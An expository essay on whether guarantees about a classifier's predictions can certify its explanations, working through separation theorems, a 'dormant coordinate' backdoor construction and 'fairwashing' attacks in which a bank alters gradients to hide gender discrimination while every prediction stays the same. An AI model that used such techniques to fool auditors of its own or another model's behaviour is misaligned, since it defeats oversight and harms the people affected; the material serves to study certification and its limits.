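# Whether guarantees about a model's predictions can certify its explanations

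## What prediction guarantees measure and what an explanation reports

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a label, often with a probability. Statisticians and computer scientists have devised several kinds of guarantee about how well such a function predicts. Explainable AI, a field that developed largely separately, produces accounts of why a model returned the answer it did. It is not obvious whether a guarantee about predictions provides any assurance about explanations, or whether explanations need their own guarantees.

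*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "explanation accuracy", which is whether a system's stated reasons correctly reflect how it produced an output, from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is right. Explanation accuracy is one of the report's four principles. The others ask that a system give reasons for its outputs, that the intended audience understand them, and that the system operate only under the conditions it was designed for and with sufficient confidence. An explanation can be false even when the decision is right, or accurate when the decision is wrong. In 2021 decision accuracy had standard measures, while researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

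A small example will serve for the definitions. A lender predicts whether applicants will repay from two numbers, income x₁ and credit record x₂, using the score

s(x) = 0.6·x₁ + 0.8·x₂ − 1.

The model predicts repayment when the score s is positive, and turns the score into a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)). An applicant with income 2 and credit record 1 has a score of 1, so the predicted probability of repayment is 0.73.

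### What it means to certify something

Certifying a property of this model requires a claim that could turn out false, a procedure that checks it, and a bound on the chance that the procedure wrongly approves it. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives a typical example, an error rate of at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99. The 0.99 refers to the random draw of the data behind the certificate, not to how sure the lender can be about the next applicant. For some properties, a mathematical proof reduces the chance of error to zero. A good benchmark result is only a measurement until someone adds the claim and the bound.

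### Four guarantees about predictions

**Calibration** concerns the probabilities. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the cases to which it assigns probability p, a share p turn out positive: of the applicants at 0.73, 73 per cent repay. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error,

ECE(f) = E | E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) |,

where X is the applicant, f(X) the predicted probability, and Y equals 1 for repayment and 0 otherwise. It is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency. This is a modest property. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that a model which ignores the applicant and always returns the overall repayment rate is perfectly calibrated.

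The ECE is also hard to measure. Practitioners usually group predictions into bins and compare averages within each bin, which can greatly underestimate the true error. In an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, a single input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the outcome is positive exactly when the input lies between 0.25 and 0.75. A constant prediction of one half is perfectly calibrated. Adding a tiny slope ε to that prediction gives every input its own output and raises the ECE from zero to one half, but the error measured with two equal-width bins is only ε/4.

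**Conformal coverage** replaces the single answer with a set of answers and controls how often the set contains the truth. In the split version, the lender fits the model on one part of the data and keeps the rest for calibration. Each calibration case gets a score that is higher when the case looks more unusual to the model. For a classifier, the score can be minus the probability of the true label. Suppose the lender has nine calibration applicants and wants 80 per cent coverage. The probabilities that the model gave to the true outcomes are, in order, 0.96, 0.92, 0.88, 0.83, 0.77, 0.71, 0.64, 0.42 and 0.30. With m calibration cases and a tolerated miss rate α, the lender takes the score at position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, counting from the least unusual. Here that is position 0.8 × 10 = 8, which gives a probability threshold of 0.42. For every new applicant, the lender now reports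 all labels with a probability of at least 0.42. The applicant at 0.73 gets the set {repay}. An applicant at 0.55 gets both labels, since default has probability 0.45, and the size of the set signals uncertainty.

The proof assumes only that the new applicant comes from the same source as the nine. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the joint ranking, so it falls within the first eight at least 80 per cent of the time. This holds even for a bad model, though a bad model yields large sets. But the guarantee is an average over applicants, as *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) stresses. Coverage of 60 per cent for a fifth of the applicants and 85 per cent for the others would satisfy it.

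**Certified robustness** concerns a single input. A classifier is robust at x with radius ε if it gives every input within distance ε of x the same label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) uses the word certificate for a radius that a program computes and that provably meets this condition. For a linear model with weights w, the radius is the absolute score divided by the length of w. The lender's weights have length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the applicant with score 1 has radius 1. The nearest point on the decision boundary is (1.4, 0.2), at distance 1 from the applicant.

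Deep networks have no such formula, and deciding exactly whether a given radius holds is NP-complete for common architectures. One alternative is to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant, a cap on how fast the scores can change as the input moves, and divide the winning class's lead by a multiple of that cap to get a radius. Another is randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote; its certificates hold only with high probability. Many methods are also conservative and, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) explains, may fail to certify a prediction that is robust. Even the exact linear formula assumes exact arithmetic, and *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes the ideal radius from the computed one, which rounding can make too large. Brau and colleagues insist that a valid radius establishes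 only that a prediction is stable; a confidently wrong prediction stays wrong throughout the ball.

**Generalisation bounds** cap the error rate on new cases. The plainest is the test-set bound. If a fixed model makes errors at rate r on n fresh cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate is at most

r + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 72 errors on 1,000 applicants and δ = 0.01, this comes to 0.072 + 0.048 = 0.12. Inverting the exact binomial distribution instead lowers the figure to about 0.09. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) describes this method, which is John Langford's.

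The formula fails if the lender used the same data to choose the model. With M candidate models, ln(M/δ) replaces ln(1/δ), so a million candidates would double the margin in this example, from 0.048 to 0.096. Neural networks have infinitely many candidates, so PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") use probability distributions over models instead. The modeller fixes one distribution, the prior, in advance and obtains another, the posterior, after training. The margin then grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior.

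Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, consider two predictors with equal prior weight. On 500 examples, one makes no mistakes and the other is wrong half the time. The posterior shifts nearly all its weight to the first, and the error bound is 6.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. They also prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds in the literature, the posterior with the best guarantee reweights the prior by empirical error alone. It therefore reweights two networks with equal training error by the same factor, however differently they work inside. The tightest bounds for deep networks come from fitting the prior to part of the data, and the result is usually close to an ordinary test-set bound on the rest.

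Researchers now apply PAC-Bayes bounds to language models. *Requential Coding* (2026) derives a bound from the compressed size of a model, and this bound improves as models grow on a fixed amount of data. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares several versions of the bound for language models used in safety oversight.

Norm-based bounds use the weights themselves. In the version that Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, take as their starting point, the true error is at most the share of training cases that the network gets wrong or gets right by a margin no greater than γ, plus a term that grows roughly as √(Φ/γ²m) for m training cases. The quantity Φ is the "spectral complexity" of the weight matrices W₁, …, W_d:

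Φ = ∏ ‖W_l‖₂² · Σ ‖W_l‖_F² / ‖W_l‖₂².

The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the most that the matrix W can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. So the product over layers limits how much the network can amplify a change in its input, and the sum over layers reflects how widely each layer spreads its weight.

### Four kinds of explanation

The simplest explanation of a prediction is the **input gradient**, the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes. For the lender's model, the gradient is (0.6, 0.8) for every applicant, so credit record counts as the more important feature. Averaging the size of the gradient over many inputs gives a sensitivity profile, which summarizes the whole model.

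The **Shapley value** comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners. Write v(S) for the score when only the features in the set S are known. With two features, the share of income is

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})],

which is its contribution when it arrives first, averaged with its contribution when it arrives second. Suppose the average applicant has income 1 and credit record 0.5, and let these averages stand in for whatever is unknown. For the applicant at (2, 1), the four values are v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 0.6, v({2}) = 0.4 and v({1,2}) = 1. Income gets 0.6 and credit record 0.4. That is the reverse of the gradient's ranking, and neither is a mistake: the gradient describes what a small change would do, while the Shapley value divides up the distance between this applicant and the average one.

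The attributions depend a good deal on how one fills in the unknown feature. Using its average regardless of the known feature is one case of interventional removal. Conditional removal instead uses the values that occur with the known feature in the data. Under conditional removal, if every applicant's credit record were exactly half their income, knowing either number would reveal the other, so v({1}) and v({2}) would both equal 1 and each feature would get 0.5.

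A **circuit** is a part of a network that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. The researcher might claim, for example, that certain units detect a short credit history and certain connections pass the result to the output. This claim is about the network's internal workings, and researchers test it by intervening on them, for instance by switching those units off.

**Reasons written by a language model** are generated in the same way as the rest of its text. For example, a model that handles loan applications can add a sentence saying that steady income decided the matter. No formula ties that sentence to the computation behind the decision the way a formula ties the gradient to the score.

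Any of these explanations can be judged separately on faithfulness and stability. Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation reports what the model computes. Stability is how little the explanation changes when the input, the model or the training data changes, and a claim of stability is meaningful only if it specifies which. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) use "robustness" when the model stays fixed and "stability" when it changes, but acknowledge that the literature is inconsistent. Because "robustness" already refers to a property of predictions, using "stability" in both cases and naming the change is less confusing.

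Their loan example shows that an explanation can be faithful without being stable. A bank tells an applicant that a low salary was the main reason for a refusal. While the applicant finds better-paid work, the bank retrains its model, and credit score becomes the main factor. Both explanations may have been faithful when the bank gave them, but they were unstable under retraining. An explainer that always names income as the main factor is perfectly stable but quite possibly unfaithful. Faithfulness is also hard to check by arithmetic. Shapley values always add up to the gap between the score and its baseline, and some researchers use this identity as a test of faithfulness. In the lender's case, the test can't distinguish a split of 0.6 and 0.4 from a split of 0.5 and 0.5, because both pass.

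### Three levels of information about a model

Computing these quantities may require any of three levels of information about the model. The certification distribution is the distribution of applicants and outcomes on which the lender tests the model, and its support is the set of applicants it can produce. The least informative level is the prediction law, which is the joint distribution of input, true label and model output on the certification distribution. The next level is the model's output on every possible input, including inputs outside the support. The most informative level is the internal computation, meaning the weights and the intermediate steps.

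Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the next. If credit record is always half of income in the lender's data, then the score x₁ − 1 agrees with the original score on every applicant in the support, even though it ignores credit record and differs from the original outside it. Similarly, a network that computes the original score can be given two extra hidden units that compute the same quantity and enter the output with opposite signs. The output stays the same on every input, but the weights are different and Φ is larger.

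*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026), a preprint built around a theorem that separates the two kinds of certificate, defines a prediction-side certificate as any quantity computable from the prediction law. It puts calibration, coverage, generalisation bounds and certified robustness in this category. Under the definitions above, calibration error, split-conformal coverage (for a fixed procedure) and the test-set bound belong there. The certified radius and the norm-based bound are harder to place. The radius depends on the model's outputs throughout a ball that may contain inputs no applicant would ever present, and the norm-based bound depends on the weight matrices.

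Explanations also concern different levels. A circuit is a claim about the internal computation. The gradient and the interventional Shapley value depend only on outputs, though possibly on outputs off the support, while the conditional Shapley value requires only the scores on the support. A written reason is itself an output, but whether it is true depends on the internal computation. Much of the dispute over whether prediction guarantees can certify explanations depends on which level each side has in mind for the guarantee and for the explanation.

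## Proofs that equal predictions allow different explanations

A separation result is a proof that two models can agree on every certificate of a stated class and still differ in their explanations. If such a result is to support the conclusion that explanations need certificates of their own, it should have seven parts:

- a class of certificates, stated precisely enough to settle whether a given certificate belongs to it;
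- an explanation that the prediction law does not already determine;
- an explicit pair of models;
- a figure for the distance between their explanations;
- a version that holds when the two models' predictions are only nearly equal;
- equal information for both sides, so that the explanation certificate does not win merely because it looks at more of the model;
- a test of the explanation that does detect the change.

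The last two parts concern whether an explanation certificate would do any better. Whether prediction certificates fall short depends on the other five.

### When a separating pair exists

Shakhovska and colleagues define a prediction-side certificate as any function C(f) = Φ(I(f)), where I(f) is the prediction law of a model f under the certification distribution P. Since I(f) is itself such a certificate, two models agree on every certificate exactly when they have the same prediction law. Split-conformal coverage also depends on which cases land in the calibration set, so the definition holds the score, the split and the random seed fixed when comparing models.

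A separating pair exists exactly when the explanation A(f) is not a function of the prediction law I(f). If A(f) is a function of I(f), two models with the same prediction law have the same explanation, so no pair separates them. If it is not, some prediction law goes with two different explanations, and the models that have them form a separating pair. This argument uses nothing about machine learning. Knowing which explanations the prediction law leaves open, and by how much, is more informative than knowing only that a separating pair exists.

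When a model outputs probabilities, the prediction law determines its conditional Shapley values, because they depend only on the scores on the support. Separation proofs of this kind therefore cannot show that two models with the same prediction law have different conditional Shapley values. The prediction law need not determine gradients, which may depend on scores off the support.

Shakhovska and colleagues state the general point as a lemma that the map from prediction-side information to structural information "is not injective". Taken literally, this is the wrong property. A non-injective map sends two different prediction laws to the same structure. Their two models have the same prediction law but different structures. This shows that no such map exists, which is the result they need.

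### Theorem 1 and the dormant coordinate

Their explanation is the sensitivity profile φ_f, here the average size of the gradient ∇s_f(x) over a set of reference inputs. They compare it with a reference profile φ₀ by

F(f) = 1 − D(φ_f, φ₀),

where D is the cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between the two profiles. They call F "explanation fidelity", though it measures distance from a reference and not faithfulness. In the theorem the reference is the profile of f, the reliable model.

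**Theorem 1.** Fix a gap β between 0 and 1 and a loss of accuracy γ between 0 and ½. One can then find models f and f′, a distribution P for certification and another, P′, for deployment, with three properties:

(i) every prediction-side certificate has the same value for both models;

(ii) F is 1 for the first model and at most 1 − β for the second;

(iii) under P′, the second model is less accurate than the first by γ or more.

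The proof constructs the pair. Take a dormant coordinate v, an input feature that is zero for every input in the support of P. The model f gives it weight 0. The model f′ is the same except that it gives v the weight W > 0, so

s_f′(x) = s_f(x) + W·v(x).

In the lender's case, v could be a box on the application form for people who come through a broker. If no applicant in the test data ticked the box, its weight doesn't affect any of the model's predictions on that data.

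For part (i), v(x) = 0 on the support, so the two models' scores match on every certified input. The models therefore have the same prediction law, and any function of that law has the same value for both.

For part (ii), the two profiles differ only in the entry for v. The published proof states that some W makes the difference large enough. For a linear model it is easy to say which. Let w be the weights of f on the other k features and |w| the length of that vector. The gradient of a linear score is the same at every input, so the choice of reference inputs makes no difference, and the profiles are

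φ_f = (|w₁|, …, |w_k|, 0) and φ_f′ = (|w₁|, …, |w_k|, W).

Their inner product is |w|², and their lengths are |w| and √(|w|² + W²). Hence

F(f′) = |w|² / ( |w| · √(|w|² + W²) ) = |w| / √(|w|² + W²).

To push this down to 1 − β, one needs

W ≥ |w| · √( 1/(1 − β)² − 1 ).

A gap of 0.5 requires a planted weight W of √3 ≈ 1.73 times |w|, and a gap of 0.9 requires about ten times |w|. The lender's weights have length 1, so W = 1.73 halves F. Shakhovska and colleagues use the weights (2.0, −1.5, 1.2, −1.0, 0.8) in their numerical check, where |w| is 3.05 and a gap of 0.5 needs W of about 5.3. F can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, so the theorem covers only β < 1.

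For part (iii), let P′ set v to 1 for everyone and leave the other features and the labels unchanged. The model f ignores v, so its accuracy stays the same, but f′ now adds W to every score. An applicant with income 1 and credit record 0 has a score of −0.4 and a repayment probability of 0.40, so f refuses the loan. With the box ticked and W = 1.73, f′ gives the same applicant a score of 1.33 and a probability of 0.79, and approves the loan. For large W, f′ approves nearly everybody, and its accuracy falls to the share of applicants who repay. If half of them repay and f is almost always right, the drop in accuracy approaches one half, which is enough for every γ in the theorem. The larger of the W values needed for parts (ii) and (iii) satisfies both.

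The loss of accuracy depends on the choice of P′ as much as on the models. If everyone who came through a broker repaid, f′ would be the more accurate model in deployment, and F would be exactly the same. So a low F can accompany a hidden fault, but the theorem is no reason to expect that it usually does. Shakhovska and colleagues say that their construction shows only that such a case can exist, and that deployed models need not contain such a coordinate. But they argue that some real failures have the same form, such as a planted backdoor trigger or a sensor channel that is silent under normal conditions. They also infer that detection requires access to the model's structure, which is a further claim and depends on what a test can observe.

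The formula for F also shows that the certified radius and the norm-based bound do not belong to the class, although Shakhovska and colleagues include certified robustness and generalisation bounds in it. On the support, f and f′ have equal scores, but f′ has the longer weight vector, so its radius is F(f′) times that of f. With W = 1.73, the radius for the applicant with score 1 falls from 1 to 0.5 if the ball allows changes in v. For a single layer with one output, the spectral complexity Φ in the norm-based bound is the squared length of the weights, which rises from 1 to 4. Both certificates change while the predictions stay the same, so neither is a function of the prediction law. The theorem still holds for the class as defined.

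### The numerical check

Shakhovska and colleagues ran the construction on synthetic data with 12 features, five of them informative and generated with the weights above. They added a column of zeros, fitted a logistic model f, and made f′ by copying the fitted weights and setting the weight on the zero column to 8.

| Measure | f | f′ |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal coverage | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| Accuracy at certification | 0.824 | 0.824 |
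| Calibration error | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| F | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy in deployment, v active | 0.824 | 0.409 |

The two models made exactly the same predictions on the test set, and their conformal scores had identical distributions. Both results were guaranteed, since 8 times 0 is 0. The run confirms that the code matches the algebra, but it can't show how often trained models look like this. Shakhovska and colleagues call the check "instrumented, not naturalistic".

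The preprint's value of F = 0.19 does not follow from its other numbers. With |w| = 3.05 and W = 8, the formula gives F = 0.36. A value of 0.19 would require weights of length about 1.55. The models use the fitted weights, which may well be shorter than those that generated the data, but the preprint does not list them. The discrepancy does not affect the theorem, because either value is a large gap.

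### Nearly dormant coordinates

A feature that marks a rare word or a backdoor trigger may well be exactly zero in every test case, but a continuous measurement is much less likely to be. The separation would be of little practical interest if it vanished as soon as v varied slightly. Theorem 2 of the same preprint covers the case where v is ε-dormant, meaning that its variance under P is at most ε². The preprint claims that every prediction-side certificate then differs between f and f′ by at most an amount that vanishes with ε, while the explanations still differ by β and behaviour under P′ still diverges.

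The preprint's methods section describes a proof that uses a Lipschitz-continuity bound and refers to the supplement for details. The supplement proves Theorem 1, its two corollaries and a proposition about combining the two kinds of certificate, but it does not appear to prove Theorem 2.

For one quantity, the average change in predicted probability, the argument is short. The logistic function σ has slope p(1 − p) at probability p, which is never more than ¼. So on any input

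| σ(s + W·v) − σ(s) | ≤ W·|v| / 4.

Averaging over P, and using the fact that the mean of |v| is at most the square root of the mean of v², gives

E | f′(X) − f(X) | ≤ (W/4) · √E[v²] ≤ W·ε / 4.

The last step requires the mean of v² to be at most ε², which a small variance does not guarantee. For example, a feature that equals 1 for every applicant has zero variance, but adding W to every score changes the predictions a great deal. The definition of ε-dormant should therefore bound the mean of v².

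With W = 1.73 and ε = 0.01, the average probability changes by at most 0.0043, while F drops to 0.5. However, a larger explanation gap needs a larger W, and the coordinate must then be closer to dormant to keep the predictions equally close.

The bound carries over to several familiar certificates. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, changes by at most Wε/2. A case's predicted label changes only if its score lies within W|v| of zero, so accuracy changes little unless many cases are that close to the decision boundary.

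"Every certificate" is too strong, though, because the class admits any function of the prediction law, including discontinuous ones such as calibration error. Suppose a feature b is +1 or −1 with equal probability and f has the score b, so it predicts 0.73 or 0.27. Let u be uniform on [0, 1] and independent of b, and let the applicant repay exactly when u is below the prediction of f. Then f is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Now let v = εu and give f′ the score b + 1.73·v. Each output of f′ comes from a single combination of b and u, so it determines whether the applicant repays. The ECE of f′ is therefore the average gap between its output and the actual outcome, which is about 0.39 for every small ε above zero. The tiny slope in the example from Angelopoulos and colleagues has the same effect.

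The problem is worse because the prediction law includes the input, so a certificate can report how often a model's output equals f's output on the same input. If v is almost never exactly zero, f′ disagrees slightly with f on almost every case, and this certificate gives 1 for f and 0 for f′, whatever the size of ε. Such a certificate would be odd in practice, but anyone who has the approved model's outputs on file could compute it.

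The argument is easier to defend for features that are rare instead of small. Let v equal 1 in a share ε² of the cases and exactly 0 in the rest. Its second moment is still ε², but f and f′ now agree outside that share. Accuracy and the Brier score can then differ by at most ε² and the ECE by at most 2ε², however large W is. With ε = 0.1, v is active in one case in a hundred. This fits another of the failures that Shakhovska and colleagues have in mind, a spurious feature that is rare in the training data and common after a shift. It is weaker than full dormancy in one respect, because a test set of 1,000 cases would almost certainly contain a few in which v is active. The qualification about functions that jump also still applies, because a certificate could depend on whether any output had changed.

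The numerical results for Theorem 2 are consistent with these narrower claims. As ε rose from zero to 0.1, the coverage gap stayed below 0.005, the accuracy gap grew in proportion to ε, and the gap in F stayed near 0.4, about half the 0.81 found in the first check. Under the linear formula, a gap of 0.4 implies a smaller planted weight, about 1.33 times |w|, though the methods section mentions only W = 8.

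### Gradients perpendicular to the data

Features that depend on one another, like a dormant coordinate, can leave part of the input space empty of data. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) used such empty regions to prove a more general separation in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, six years before the preprint by Shakhovska and colleagues.

The flat case needs only linear algebra. Suppose inputs have D features but the data lie on a flat surface of lower dimension d. Every data point then satisfies D − d equations

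ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾ · x = bᵢ,

where each vector ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾ is perpendicular to the surface. Take a logistic model g(x) = σ(w·x + c) and define

g̃(x) = σ( w·x + Σᵢ λᵢ (ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾·x − bᵢ) + c ).

Each bracket is zero on the data, so the two models give the same output there for any choice of the numbers λᵢ. But the gradient of the score changes from w to w + Σᵢ λᵢŵ⁽ⁱ⁾, and anyone can give its perpendicular part any value by choosing the λᵢ.

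If the credit record of each of the lender's applicants is half of income, the equation is 0.5·x₁ − x₂ = 0 and the perpendicular vector is (0.5, −1). Adding λ times this vector to the weights (0.6, 0.8) gives the income-only score x₁ − 1 when λ = 0.8 and the credit-only score 2x₂ − 1 when λ = −1.2. Both agree with the original score for every such applicant. Theorem 1 uses the special case where the equation is v = 0 and λ = W.

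Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank whose model discriminates by gender, with weight 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It then adds 1,000 times the vector (0, 0.4, −1) to the weights, making them 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on taxes. Because this vector is perpendicular to every real applicant's data, every decision on a real applicant stays the same, but gender's share of the total absolute weight falls from 90 per cent to less than a tenth of one per cent. Unlike in Theorem 1, where only the model with the altered explanation has the hidden fault, both models here discriminate, and the alteration hides it.

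For curved data the argument uses manifolds, which are smooth surfaces of any dimension. Two theorems carry it.

The extension theorem applies to a d-dimensional manifold S properly embedded in a D-dimensional one. Let f be any smooth function on S, and let v be a smooth vector field on S that is perpendicular to S at every point. Then there is a smooth function F on the whole D-dimensional manifold that equals f on S and whose gradient at each point of S is the gradient of f plus v.

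To prove this, one works first in a small region, with coordinates in which S is the set where the last D − d coordinates are zero. There one defines

F(x) = f(x₁, …, x_d) + Σ_{i>d} vᵢ(x₁, …, x_d) · xᵢ.

On S the sum is zero, leaving f. The derivative with respect to each xᵢ beyond the first d is the chosen value vᵢ. Smooth weights that add up to one at every point then combine the regional functions into a single function. On S all the regional functions have the same value and the derivatives of the weights add up to zero, so combining them does not change the gradient. Anders and colleagues suspect that the result is obvious to differential geometers but could not find it in the literature.

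**The manifold theorem.** Let g be a classifier on D-dimensional inputs with bounded derivatives, let the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold S, and let h be any target explanation. Then there is a classifier g̃ that equals g everywhere on S, and so has the same training, validation and test loss, and whose gradient satisfies, at every point x of S,

(1/D) · Σᵢ ( ∇ᵢg̃(x) − hᵢ(x) )² ≤ d/D.

The proof applies the extension theorem with the perpendicular part of h as the chosen vectors. The D − d perpendicular components then match the target exactly, and the other d components remain those of g. If g and h are rescaled so that no component exceeds ½ in absolute value, each of those d components has a squared error of at most 1, so the mean squared error over all D components is at most d/D. Anders and colleagues estimated that the data surface has 30 dimensions for their 784-pixel images of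 digits and clothing. The bound would then be 0.038, where the largest possible error is 1. They prove the same bound for the gradient multiplied by the input, and for one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes relevance scores backwards through a network.

The bound holds in coordinates aligned with the manifold, and pixel coordinates generally are not. Suppose the data lie on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ = … = x_D, so that d = 1, and suppose the gradient is ½ in every pixel and the target is −½ in every pixel. Both vectors point along the diagonal, and changing the gradient in that direction would change the predictions. In coordinates aligned with the diagonal, both vectors must be divided by √D to meet the ½ limit. The error is then 1/D, as the theorem guarantees, but the gradient still points exactly opposite to the target. A vector with no special relation to the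 data has, on average, d/D of its squared length along the manifold, so the theorem is a fair guide to typical targets but a poor one to targets chosen to defeat it.

This result is more general than Theorem 1. It starts from any classifier with bounded derivatives and leads to almost any explanation, whereas Theorem 1 needs only one suitable pair. The two models have the same outputs on S, and therefore the same prediction law for every certification distribution whose support lies in S, but their outputs elsewhere may differ. The part of the gradient that runs along S is also the same for both models, because the outputs on S determine it.

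### Adding the same function to every logit

Another separation holds fixed much more than the prediction law. A classifier with several classes usually computes one number per class, the logit zᵢ, and converts these into probabilities with the softmax function

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that one can add any function g(x) to all the logits without changing the model's probabilities on any input, because the factor e^(g(x)) cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax. The loss and its gradient also stay the same, but the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g(x).

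The lender's model fits this form with logit s for repayment and logit 0 for default. Subtracting 0.6·x₁ from both leaves 0.8·x₂ − 1 for repayment and −0.6·x₁ for default. Their difference is still s, so every possible applicant gets the same probability as before. But the gradient of the repayment logit is now (0, 0.8), so income seems to play no part in the decision.

The two versions are identical at the second level of information, the model's output on all inputs, and differ only in their internal computation. An auditor who queried them anywhere, even far from the data, would find no difference between them, whereas the pairs in Theorem 1 and the manifold theorem give different outputs as soon as someone tries an input off the support.

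Gradients of the probabilities are immune to this shift, for the simple reason that two functions that are equal everywhere have equal gradients. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, also verify it through the chain rule. The derivative of the probability of class c with respect to a feature x is

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · Σᵢ (δᵢ_c − pᵢ) · ∂zᵢ/∂x,

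where δᵢ_c is 1 if i = c and 0 otherwise. Adding t(x) to every logit adds p_c · ∂t/∂x · Σᵢ(δᵢ_c − pᵢ), and the sum is 1 − 1 = 0. Their companion paper, *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023), demonstrates the contrast on an image classifier. The alteration moved the heat maps computed from logits and left those computed from probabilities where they were.

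The shift exposes a deeper problem than a poor choice of explanation. Lerma and Lucas generally recommend using the probabilities, although they note that the gradients of the probabilities can become very small when a model is confident, and that some methods may then do better with logits. Srinivas and Fleuret interpret the logit gradient differently, by reading e^(zᵢ(x)) as an unnormalised joint density of inputs and classes. Adding g(x) then changes how likely the model implicitly takes the input x to be, without changing the probability of each class given x. On this reading, the logit gradient carries information about a density that the classifier never uses to choose between classes. If F comes from the logit of one class in a softmax classifier, it has the same problem, and can fall even when no output has changed anywhere.

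Differentiating probabilities instead of scores does not protect against the other two constructions. With a dormant coordinate, the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the score. This factor is the same for both models on the support, so it rescales their profiles equally there and F does not change. The manifold theorem applies to any smooth function one differentiates, including the probability.

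Srinivas and Fleuret also give an example of small deviations. They add a wave of tiny height ε and high frequency m to the loss. The loss then changes by at most ε, and they bound the change in its gradient, summed over D features, by m·ε·D. Because this is only an upper bound, a direct calculation is needed to show that the gradient can change a lot. Adding 0.001·sin(10,000·x₁) to the lender's score changes the predicted probability by at most 0.00025 on any input. But the slope with respect to income, which was 0.6, now swings between −9.4 and 10.6, with an average size of about 6.4, and F falls to about 0.7. No feature is dormant here, and the gradient changes along the data as well as perpendicular to it. So the part of the gradient that exactly equal predictions would fix is no longer fixed when the predictions are only nearly equal. The harm in part (iii) of Theorem 1 does not occur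 here, because under any deployment distribution the two models give almost the same answer to every applicant, apart from the few who were already at the decision boundary.

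## Proofs that tie explanations to predictions

Each separation proof uses an explanation that can change while the model's outputs on the support stay the same. If an explanation depends only on those outputs, models with the same predictions must have the same explanations, and models with close predictions must have close explanations. Other theorems connect explanations to smoothness, calibration and generalisation, but most need information about inputs that would never occur in practice.

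### Removing features without leaving the support

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, analyse explanations that remove features and record how the output changes. Every such method needs a rule for filling in the removed features and a rule for turning the resulting outputs into one score per feature. With only the features in a set S known, the output is

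f(x_S) = E[ f(x_S, Z) ],

where Z stands for random values of the other features. Under conditional removal, Z follows the distribution of those features among cases that share the known values x_S. Under interventional removal, Z ignores x_S and is either a fixed baseline or a draw from the features' overall distribution. Leave-one-out, a simpler rule than the Shapley value, compares the full output with the output after removing a single feature.

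Suppose the outputs of f and f′ differ by at most δ at every input in the support. Conditional removal fills in only combinations that can occur in the data, so f(x_S) − f′(x_S) is an average of differences no larger than δ. Hence

|f(x_S) − f′(x_S)| ≤ δ for every set S.

This is Lemma 5 of the paper. With δ = 0, it means that the two models get equal attributions. For nearly equal models, note that a Shapley value is a weighted average of terms f(x_{S∪{i}}) − f(x_S), each of which can change by at most 2δ. Over d features this gives

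‖φ(f, x) − φ(f′, x)‖ ≤ 2√d · δ,

where φ is the vector of attributions. If two models' probabilities never differ by more than 0.01 on the support, their conditional Shapley vectors are at most 0.028 apart with two features and at most 0.2 apart with 100. Leave-one-out obeys the same bound. For interventional removal the inequality also holds, but δ must then cap the difference between the models on all inputs, including those off the support.

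A model with two identical features makes the contrast plain. Let x₁ and x₂ always be equal, with mean 0, and compare f = x₁ with f′ = x₂. The two models agree on every case in the data. For the case (2, 2), the outputs with some features removed are:

| Known features | f, interventional | f′, interventional | Either model, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
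| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Shapley values** | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

Interventional removal evaluates the models at (2, 0) and (0, 2), inputs that never occur, where their predictions differ by 2. Conditional removal gives the two features equal credit whichever one the model uses, because each feature's value determines the other's.

Lin and colleagues ran a four-feature version using two logistic models with coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1). When the first two features were identical, the models' conditional Shapley values were almost the same, while their interventional ones could differ widely. As they lowered the correlation between these features, the models' predictions on the data began to differ, and the advantage of conditional removal shrank.

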